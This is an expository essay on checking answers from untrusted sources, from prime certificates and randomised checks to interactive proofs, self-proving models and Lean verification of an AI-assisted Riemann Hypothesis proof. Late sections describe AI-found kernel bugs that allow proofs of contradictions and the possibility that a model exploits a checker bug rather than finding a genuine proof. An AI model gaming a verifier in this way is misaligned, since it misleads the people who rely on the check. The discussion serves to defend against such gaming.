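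The box's second claim, that a number is prime, can also have a certificate. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short one. For 13, it consists of the number 2 and the factorisation 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The verifier divides three powers of 2 by 13. The remainder is 1 for 2^12, but 12 for 2^(12/2) = 64 and 3 for 2^(12/3) = 16. The powers of 2 therefore run through twelve different remainders before they repeat. None of these remainders shares a factor with 13, and together they are all the numbers from 1 to 12, so 13 is prime.

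The box computes only the first of these remainders. For 341 that remainder is 1, but the remainder for 2^(340/2) is also 1, so the certificate fails. To produce a certificate for a 300-digit prime n by Pratt's method, somebody has to factorise n − 1, which may be very hard. The verifier only has to check the factors, using smaller certificates to confirm that they are prime.

### A multiplication method found by a machine

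A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices A and B takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the result comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, which takes four. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method to multiply the grids, and again for each product of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

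In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a method for multiplying 4x4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best programs. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) then gave a method that needs no complex numbers. In October 2026 Dumas, Pernet and colleagues reduced the additions and other simple steps in that method from 315 to 204, in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*.

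A smaller example shows how such savings are possible. Computing ac, bd and ad + bc directly takes four multiplications. We can use three if we compute ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), then subtract the first two from the third. Multiplying out the brackets gives ac + ad + bc + bd, so the subtraction leaves ad + bc. This proves that the method works for all numbers, and the reader can check the proof without knowing how anyone thought of the method.

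The 4×4 method can be checked in the same way, by computer. The method fits into three tables of 768 numbers each, which are the coefficients for combining the entries of A and B into 48 products and the products into the answer. A program multiplies everything out with letters in place of the entries. Each of the 16 entries of the answer could contain any of 256 terms, such as a₁₁b₂₃, so the program compares 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. Because the letters can stand for any numbers, a full match proves that the method works for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

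It proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but doesn't show whether 47 would be. Dumas and colleagues mention that 47 are enough in a special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Saving one multiplication matters because the entries of a 4×4 matrix can themselves be matrices, so the saving recurs at each level. Matrices with about a million rows need ten levels, and using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level saves about 19 per cent of the total.

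### Random checks that come close to proof

Suppose the box multiplies two matrices, A and B, and prints the answer C. Repeating the multiplication would check C, but for matrices with 1,000 rows the usual method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster check. The checker tosses a coin for each column to get a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C multiplied by r. If C is correct, the two results always agree. Each trial takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

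Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the box prints 51 instead of 50. There are four equally likely lists r:

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | yes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | yes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | no |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | no |

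The wrong answer passes the check in two cases out of four. For any size of matrix and any mistake, the chance of passing is at most 1/2. If an entry in column j of C is wrong by d, and all the other coin tosses stay fixed, changing the toss for column j from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results by d in that entry's row. The difference can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two tosses reveals the mistake. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 independent trials.

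The Miller-Rabin test, which builds on work that Gary Miller published in 1976 and Michael Rabin in 1980, does something similar for primes. It searches for a witness, a number b whose powers show that n is not prime. To test n = 341 with b = 2, we halve 340 until we reach an odd number, 85. Dividing 2^85 by 341 leaves remainder 32. Squaring 32 gives 1,024, which leaves remainder 1, so 341 divides 32² − 1, which is 31 × 33. A prime that divides a product of two numbers must divide at least one of them, but 341 divides neither 31 nor 33, so 341 is not prime and 2 is a witness. The box missed this because it checked only the final remainder.

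Rabin proved that if an odd number n is not prime, at least three-quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses, each of which proves that n is not prime. A tester who picks a number below n at random therefore fails to find a witness with probability at most 1/4. After 20 such trials, the chance of having found none is at most 1/4^20, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

These figures give the chance that a wrong answer passes. How far to trust an answer that has passed also depends on how common wrong answers are, as with the workshop's boxes. About one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime. If a random 300-digit number passes 20 trials, the chance that it is not prime is at most about 1 in 1.6 billion. If only one in a million of the numbers that a very bad box labels prime is actually prime, the chance of error after 20 trials is still at most about one in a million, and ten more trials divide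 that bound by roughly another million.

So even a tester who has little trust in the box needs only a few more trials. The bounds of 1/2 and 1/4 hold for every wrong answer, because the tester makes the random choices after seeing the answer. Unlike the 3/n bound, they do not require the question to come from the same source as earlier ones.

But the box must not be able to predict the random choices. In 1995 François Arnault published a 397-digit number that is not prime but passes the Miller-Rabin test for every prime b below 307. A tester who always used the same small values of b would accept it as prime.

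### Checking a program while using it

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed building checks like these into ordinary software. Their checker receives a program's answer to one question and may ask the program others. It must almost always accept if the program is right on all questions, and almost always report a fault if the answer being checked is wrong, however the program answers other questions. The checker must also do less work than a program that solves the problem, so that it isn't just a second attempt with similar mistakes.

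In one of their examples, a program must decide whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the numbering of their points. If the program answers "yes", the checker can ask it further questions to find a renumbering that turns G into H, which is a certificate. If the program answers "no", the checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, renumbers a copy of it at random and asks the program whether the copy is the same as G.

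If G and H are different networks, a correct program will answer "yes" to a copy of G and "no" to a copy of H. But if they are the same, the scrambled copy doesn't reveal how the coin fell, so any program will give the expected reply only half the time. The checker can therefore gain confidence in a "no" that has no known short certificate.

### Questioning a more powerful prover

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had already described a more general arrangement in 1985, the interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover who may have unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) gives the two usual requirements: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), and no prover can convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), except with some small probability.

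The verifier's questions have to be partly random. *iSMC* (2026), a paper on certifying the results of verification software, points out that interaction adds nothing otherwise. If the prover could predict all the questions, it could write down the answers in advance as an ordinary certificate.

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum that is too long to add up. For example, suppose a prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy add up to 10 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the true total is 9.

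The verifier first asks for a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The correct formula is 7x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9. To defend the total of 10, the prover must send a different line, such as 8x + 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so they almost certainly differ at an x that the verifier picks at random from a million numbers.

Suppose the verifier picks 5. The false line gives 41 there and the true line gives 36, so the prover now has to defend the false claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41, which requires a false formula for g(5, y). The verifier then picks a random y and calculates g at that one point. This exposes the lie unless one of the two random numbers fell where a true line and a false line cross. The chance of that is at most two in a million.

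This saves no work with two variables, but with 100 variables the verifier would need only 100 rounds and one calculation of g, instead of adding up about 10^30 values. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) verifies the method in Isabelle, a proof checker. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take an enormous amount of time. One such question is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A written certificate for that answer might need a reply to every possible defence.

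### Convincing someone without telling them anything else

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing more. A common illustration uses two balls that differ only in colour, one red and one green. Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the balls are different. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them.

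If the balls were the same colour, Anna would be right half the time, and her chance of giving 20 correct replies in a row would be less than one in a million. Ben becomes convinced that the balls differ but does not find out which is red. He already knows whether he swapped them, so he could have written down an honest Anna's replies himself.

For the same reason, Ben can't use a record of the replies to convince anyone else, since he and Anna could have agreed on them beforehand. Ben also learns nothing about how Anna tells the balls apart. A chick sexer could use this method to show a sceptic that she sees some difference between two chicks, though the difference might be a spot on the down rather than their sex.

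### Training models to prove their answers

A language model could be the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, a student whose language model scores 90 per cent on algebra tests and has answered a question with 42. To let Bob check that particular answer, they propose training the model to prove its answers to a verifier, a short program that people have written and shown to be sound.

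A Self-Proving model is scored by the proportion of questions on which it convinces a verifier that its answer is correct. This proportion is an average, like a test score, whereas the verifier's soundness applies to every question and every possible model, including one designed to deceive.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The proof is a pair of integers, here −1 and 3, such that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 divides the left side of the equation, so it also divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A wrong answer always fails, because either it doesn't divide both numbers or no such pair exists.

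On 1,000 new pairs of numbers, a model trained only to answer was right 99.8 per cent of the time but could not prove anything. One trained on examples of answers with proofs was right 98.8 per cent of the time and proved 60.3 per cent of its answers. Further training, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof, raised the proportion proved to about 78 per cent. The best model, which had also learned from some of the intermediate steps in calculating the proof, was right 98.6 per cent of the time and proved 96.0 per cent of its answers.

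A user who asked the best model 1,000 questions could expect about 960 proved answers, all of them correct. Of the other 40, about 26 would be correct and 14 wrong, and the user could not tell which were wrong without more work. The most accurate model gives slightly more correct answers but provides no way to identify its mistakes.

The best model did more than copy the steps it had seen, since it also proved answers for pairs of numbers that need more steps than the training examples showed. But a few lines of ordinary code can find greatest common divisors and prove them without mistakes, so the experiment shows that the training works, not that the model is useful. Each task also needed its own model and verifier. The verifier in this experiment sent the model no queries, so the proofs were ordinary certificates.

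Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers widely use to train reasoning models, as a version of their method of rewarding accepted proofs. However, developers often give these rewards when an answer matches one they already know, and a user who later asks a new question gets no proof with the reply.

Other researchers train the verifier as well. *Neural Interactive Proofs* points out that Self-Proving models depend on verifiers that people design by hand. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve a problem and trains another to write a proof of whatever answer the first one gave. A verifier then rates the proof. Training the verifier could extend the idea to questions for which nobody can write an exact checking program. But a trained verifier is usually another opaque system, so a user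 who trusts it is relying on its track record again.

People are imperfect verifiers too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly. If Bob makes a mistake in his long division, he may accept a wrong answer even though the method is sound.

### Does a random check give mathematical knowledge?

Mathematicians will use a number in encryption if it has passed the Miller-Rabin test, but they will not add it to the list of largest known primes without a deductive proof that it is prime. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looks for an aim connected with knowledge that would justify this difference and finds none that satisfies him.

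The obvious reason to require a proof is to avoid mistakes, but Fallis replies that proofs can contain mistakes too. He compares the Miller-Rabin test with dividing n by every number from 2 up to its square root, which proves that n is prime if it finds no divisor. The division method takes far more calculations, so there are more chances to make a mistake. This supports his argument less than it seems to, because most of those mistakes would not make a composite number look prime. That would take a mistake in one of the few divisions that should leave no remainder.

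Long proofs support Fallis's position better, since a mistake in any essential step can invalidate the whole proof. Easwaran mentions the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to about 10,000 pages in hundreds of publications. No one person has been able to follow all of it. Mathematicians accept the theorem, although it is hard to be sure that the chance of a serious error is below one in a trillion.

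Mathematicians accept trying every divisor as proof that a number is prime, even though this doesn't explain why it is prime. This counts against the suggestion, which Fallis also considers, that they want to understand why a result is true. They may value deduction for its own sake, or dislike being wrong through bad luck, but he thinks these explanations leave it unclear what anyone gains.

Easwaran answers that a proof is transferable. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* defines this to mean that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem using only what they already know and the information in the proof. Suppose an author reports that 20 values of b revealed no witness against n. A reader can repeat the calculations but can't tell from the text whether the author chose the values at random. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n may fail to be witnesses,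 so a dishonest author could have a huge number of misleading values to choose from. Fixing the list in advance, such as by using the digits of π, would not remove the problem, because the author might then choose n to suit the list, as Arnault did with the small primes.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that a suspicious reader can choose new random values and run the test again. Published proofs also leave work to readers, who may each check a statement such as "3/10 is less than 4/13" in a different way. Jackson thinks the random numbers an author used belong to the history of the result, like a remark about how the author first found a proof, and that the mathematics consists of the claim and the method for testing it.

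Easwaran anticipated this reply, arguing that readers who run their own trials get new evidence rather than the author's argument. That is true, but it makes little practical difference when the trials take a few seconds on a computer. Transferability matters more when the check takes a long time, or when the random questions came from a verifier whose honesty nobody can now confirm. Fallis later acknowledged, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, that he had considered only what individual mathematicians want, not what the community needs.

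Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, gives a different reason for denying that the result is knowledge. Suppose that either all the balls in an urn are white or more than three-quarters are black. You draw 20 balls, putting each back, and all are white. If you know from this that every ball is white, you also know that the next one won't be black. Hamami compares this with a lottery, where most philosophers deny that a ticket holder knows before the draw that the ticket will lose, however poor its chances. Similarly, someone who knew from 20 trials that n is prime could deduce that any given untried number is not a witness, but Hamami thinks they do not know that.

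The comparison is imperfect because drawing 20 white balls is evidence about what is in the urn, while a lottery ticket gives its owner no evidence about the draw. Hamami accepts this difference but argues that it does not make the belief about the next ball knowledge. His argument is about what counts as knowledge, and it does not make errors any more likely. For primes, mathematicians can also avoid the dispute by using a method that Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published in 2002. It always determines whether a number is prime, makes no random choices, and takes a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the number of digits.

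### Answers that have no such check

To write a verifier, a programmer needs an exact definition of a right answer and a way to compare the box's answer with it. The forecast that a patient will relapse within a year is exact enough, but its truth depends on something that hasn't happened yet. The box could prove that the forecast follows from the patient's records and a certain statistical model, but somebody would still have to find out whether the model fits real patients, which no calculation on those records could show.

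A diagnosis is already true or false when it is made, and some diagnoses come with near-certificates. If the box reports a broken bone and marks the place on an X-ray, a doctor who looks there will often see the break. If it reports that nothing is broken, there is no place to mark, just as there was no route to print when the 50 towns had none. The doctor must then search the whole image or order another scan. A new scan or a biopsy may settle the question, but it is a further measurement that can be wrong and sometimes carries risks.

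People often don't agree on what makes a judgement of quality correct. Suppose the box picks one of three essays as the best. A program can check that an essay is under 1,000 words and that its quotations match their sources, but two careful readers may prefer different essays without either having made a mistake. The box's owner could ask a panel to vote, but the vote would only measure how many members agree with the box's choice.

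## What does a proof settle when nobody can read it?

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem about maps. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. In 1976 Appel and Haken replaced it with a computer-assisted proof, which started an argument about whether a person has to be able to read a proof.

### The four-colour theorem

Most of Kempe's method was sound. Suppose some maps need five colours, and consider one with as few regions as possible. If one of its regions has only three neighbours, merging that region into one of them gives a map with fewer regions, so four colours are enough for the new map. When the region is restored, its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the region itself, so the original map did not need five. Kempe also dealt correctly with regions that have four neighbours. Every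 map has a region with at most five neighbours, so only the case of five was left, and he made his mistake there.

Appel and Haken replaced that case with their 1,834 larger arrangements of regions. They argued by hand that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of these, and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that it could not contain any.

Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it, and that nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who come to trust a genius called Simon. Simon proves his results at first but later only announces them, and his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" was the same kind of step, although we have better evidence for trusting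 computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon. He therefore called our knowledge of the theorem empirical, a conclusion that Duede and Davey reject.

Readers had trouble with the part done by hand too. In the 1990s four mathematicians found a simpler computer proof with 633 arrangements, and remarked that, as far as they knew, nobody had checked all of Appel and Haken's handwritten part. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished a formal proof of the theorem in Coq, a proof checker. Coq checked both parts, so a sceptic now had to doubt a program used for many unrelated proofs instead of one written for this theorem alone.

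### How a proof checker works

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements ending in the theorem, where each statement is an axiom or follows by modus ponens from two earlier ones (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted a paper in this form. Papers leave out steps that readers can supply, but a formal proof must include them.

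For example, let S(n) be the number after n, and define addition by two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Then 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4. A program can check this without any understanding of numbers, just by comparing symbols to confirm that each step fits one of the rules or the definition of a numeral.

In Lean, a small part of the software called the kernel does this checking. People write Lean proofs with the help of much larger programs that search for steps. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which uses Lean to verify part of a cryptographic system, explains that nobody has to trust those programs because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce. Nobody has to trust a language model either, since the kernel checks a step in the same way whether Claude found it by insight or after a thousand bad guesses.

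The kernel also needs axioms to start from, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets us pick a member from any nonempty collection. The third lets us treat equivalent things as equal, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. This list also exposes unfinished work, because writing "sorry" in place of a missing step in effect adds an axiom that proves whatever the step needed.

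A file can be written to bypass the kernel. *AXLE* (2026), a paper about software for checking Lean proofs, describes a test case that adds a false statement to Lean's store of proved results with the check switched off. A simpler tool accepts the file, but a stricter one rejects it after running everything in the store through the kernel again from a clean start.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

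For numbers s greater than 1, Riemann's zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann Hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2.

Levent Alpöge announced his proof in a four-page note and released the proof only as Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he wrote that a full written version would be unreadable and described a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. He also admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he was presenting the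 argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

The proof's general plan is clear enough to describe. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three stages. The chain gives an upper bound on a certain sum over prime numbers. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, the sum would exceed this bound. A zero with real part between 0 and 1/2 would have a mirror image with real part greater than 1/2, so it can't exist either.

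Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records the checks he ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the day of the announcement. All 175,187 modules, the files that make up the proof, compiled without errors, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. He then replayed every module through Lean's kernel. A separately written kernel, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted its 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, accepted every module, although five passed only after he raised a limit on the number of steps. Older versions of two checkers neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition in it.

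Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. He published the files and instructions, so a suspicious reader can repeat the work without relying on that tool. The fastest check takes less than four minutes on a computer with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, published the statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They expressed "full confidence" in the proof and reported that dozens of people had compiled it and that several more checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it.

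Since then the proof has become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two new versions written by Claude, one of about 300,000 lines of code and the other of about 76,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports how they did it. Outsiders had already tried deleting everything the final theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8 per cent. Sernau instead replaced each defined term with its definition, which produced one long argument. He then looked for shortcuts that the divisions between files had hidden, and repackaged the result. Some parts needed new mathematical arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer.

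At one line a second, a person could read the short version's 76,000 lines in under three working days, compared with about 590 for the longer version. But nobody understands a proof at that speed, and ITHome reports that no mathematician had yet read all of the short version. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that on 23 November Alpöge said he had been joking about the 250,000 pages. He was referring to the written draft, so the joke does not affect the Lean code.

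Written explanations have followed, but they have gaps. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published an account of the main ideas, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two others, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which AI systems largely wrote and nobody has independently reviewed in full. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) offered a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but she states in the abstract that the paper does not derive one of the bounds it needs.

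According to Root.cz, no one had documented a serious error in Alpöge's proof by the beginning of December. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026), so the listing does not indicate doubt about the checks.

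### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led efforts to formalise mathematics, set out four questions to ask before accepting a theorem as correct because a computer checked it.

He asks first whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem that people have in mind. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right:

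∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as meaningful, but no correct proof of it can exist.

In this case the mistake would at least prevent anyone from claiming success. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. If a careless author restricted n to numbers that are both at least 3 and less than 3, no such numbers would exist, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of a line or two.

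The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is short, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it in Mathlib before Alpöge released anything. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula uses n + 1 because n can be 0, so the excluded values are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value at every input, so the statement excludes 1 to avoid relying on this artificial value.

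Other statements are much harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against random slips, which would probably have made the statement false, but not against a slip that made the statement easier to prove.

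Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without an error. When Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile the 13 million lines. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in isolation from his other files, because code written by an AI could in principle delete them.

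His remaining questions are whether the code proves the intended statement and whether the proof is valid. A large project could define its own "RiemannHypothesis" with a different meaning, and the final line would still look right. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. To check the proof's validity, they ran the checkers on an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing in the original files could interfere with them.

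### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by its models. Buzzard counts about 290 results that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and that he has no reason to expect the other results to fail his tests. When he wrote, people had not yet carried out those tests on many of the manuscripts. OpenAI has retracted three manuscripts that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

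Outside mathematicians have begun to fill in some of the gaps. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several formal proofs they have written for the October results. The paper itself deals with working out how well the inside of an object conducts electricity from measurements on its surface. OpenAI had published a Lean proof that certain irregular materials can give the same measurements, but there was still no formal proof of the theorem that certain smooth materials cannot.

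Even when a written proof and its formal version state the same theorem, their arguments may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone told only that Lean had verified the proof might think the original was sound.

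They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof, announced in September, that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. At one point the written proof bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean code uses m + 5, which gives a weaker result. Where the written proof estimates an effect of pressure, the Lean code has a different bound and a different argument for it.

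Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, for which the weaker bound was enough, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wanted to use the stronger bound in other work could not cite the Lean code for it and would have to check the written argument. The long accounts of the Riemann proof need the same care, since the checkers examined Alpöge's code and not the explanations that people and models have written since.

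They also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, however much computing time it has. This is a worst-case result, and their examples show that comparing one particular paper with its formal proof is slow but possible.

### When the checker has a bug

A faulty kernel can be much worse than a faulty step in a proof. If a bug lets someone prove one contradiction, they can then prove any statement, much as they could with Prior's "tonk".

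In 2026 AI systems became good at finding such bugs. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), version 4.32.1 of Lean fixed a kernel bug that somebody had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI had reported after using AI to attack the software. An OpenAI agent had found two different ways to use one of these three to prove a contradiction.

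Sutherland compiled Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with version 4.33.1. Unless the developers had already corrected the last three faults in that version, it might have accepted a proof that exploited one of them. Acceptance by other kernels therefore added evidence that the proof was valid.

Separately written checkers give some protection, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. But they can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did. DeMillo and Lipton report in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and that nanoda missed the error too. Agreement between the two checkers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

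A stronger response is to prove that a checker cannot accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, came to write con-leche, which he had just finished when Alpöge made his announcement. The idea is to translate everything in Lean into set theory. In Lean, a proof belongs to the statement it proves roughly as 3 belongs to the natural numbers. The translation turns each statement into a set and each proof of it into a member of that set. A contradiction becomes the empty set, which has no members, so if everything the checker accepts has a correct translation, it can never accept a proof of a contradiction.

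In July Breitner tried to write a checker that would produce a set-theoretic justification for each step it checked. It could handle a good part of Mathlib, but was too slow for practical use. Con-leche instead comes with a general proof that covers every possible input file. The proof also answers the worry that Lean's rules themselves might be contradictory, which agreement between programs cannot rule out. If the rules were contradictory, even a perfectly written checker would accept false theorems.

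The guarantee still depends on set theory and on whatever checks the proof about con-leche. Another proof could support that check, but that proof would need checking too. People have to stop somewhere, and they stop at assumptions that mathematicians already make and programs that many people have examined.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, the assumptions can be fairly modest. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is true exactly when, for every whole number n from 1 upwards, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

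H + e^H × ln(H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the formula gives a limit of about 28.3. If the Riemann Hypothesis were false, some n would exceed its limit, and a long enough calculation would show it. Lean's logic can express any such calculation, so it could then be used to prove the hypothesis false. Because the hypothesis has already been proved true in Lean, the logic would contain a contradiction. If the logic contains no contradiction and the checkers applied it correctly, the hypothesis is therefore true. Checking the formula for billions of values of n would not justify that conclusion, for the same reason that 906 million successes did not establish Pólya's conjecture.

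A model might also exploit a bug deliberately, because that could be easier than finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to. With con-leche, an agent would have less to gain from trying.

### An argument that people can take apart

If Claude had only printed "The Riemann Hypothesis is true," mathematicians would have learned almost nothing, since most of them already believed it. The Lean files also contain the argument, which is too long to read in full, but anyone can open it at any point and check why a particular line follows.

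People used this access almost at once. Within a day, the online guide had mapped the argument in 14 parts, each linked to the relevant code. An analysis of the original version found that only 6.6 per cent of it belongs to the final argument. The rest builds the necessary tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Rubinstein has arranged the main argument in 15 steps. Sernau and Claude could look for a shorter route and have a machine confirm that each change was sound. Axiom has announced an extension to a wider family of functions, although its Lean code still assumes three statements from the literature without proof.

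The files do not show how Claude found the argument. They justify the length of the chain of theta lifts, but do not record what led Claude to suggest it. The proof is therefore not a faithful explanation of Claude's reasoning, and it does not have to be, because the theorem depends only on the reasoning in the proof. Ramanujan could not say how he reached his formulas either, and the mathematicians who later proved them did not need to know.

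The proof also differs from chick sexing, where the experts could not describe the patterns they were responding to and Biederman and Shiffrar had to discover them. Readers of the Lean files already have every step, but they lack a short account of which steps matter. It took five days to shorten the proof by a factor of more than 200, so some of its unreadability came from the way Claude first wrote it, not from the theorem.

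### Does a proof have to be understood?

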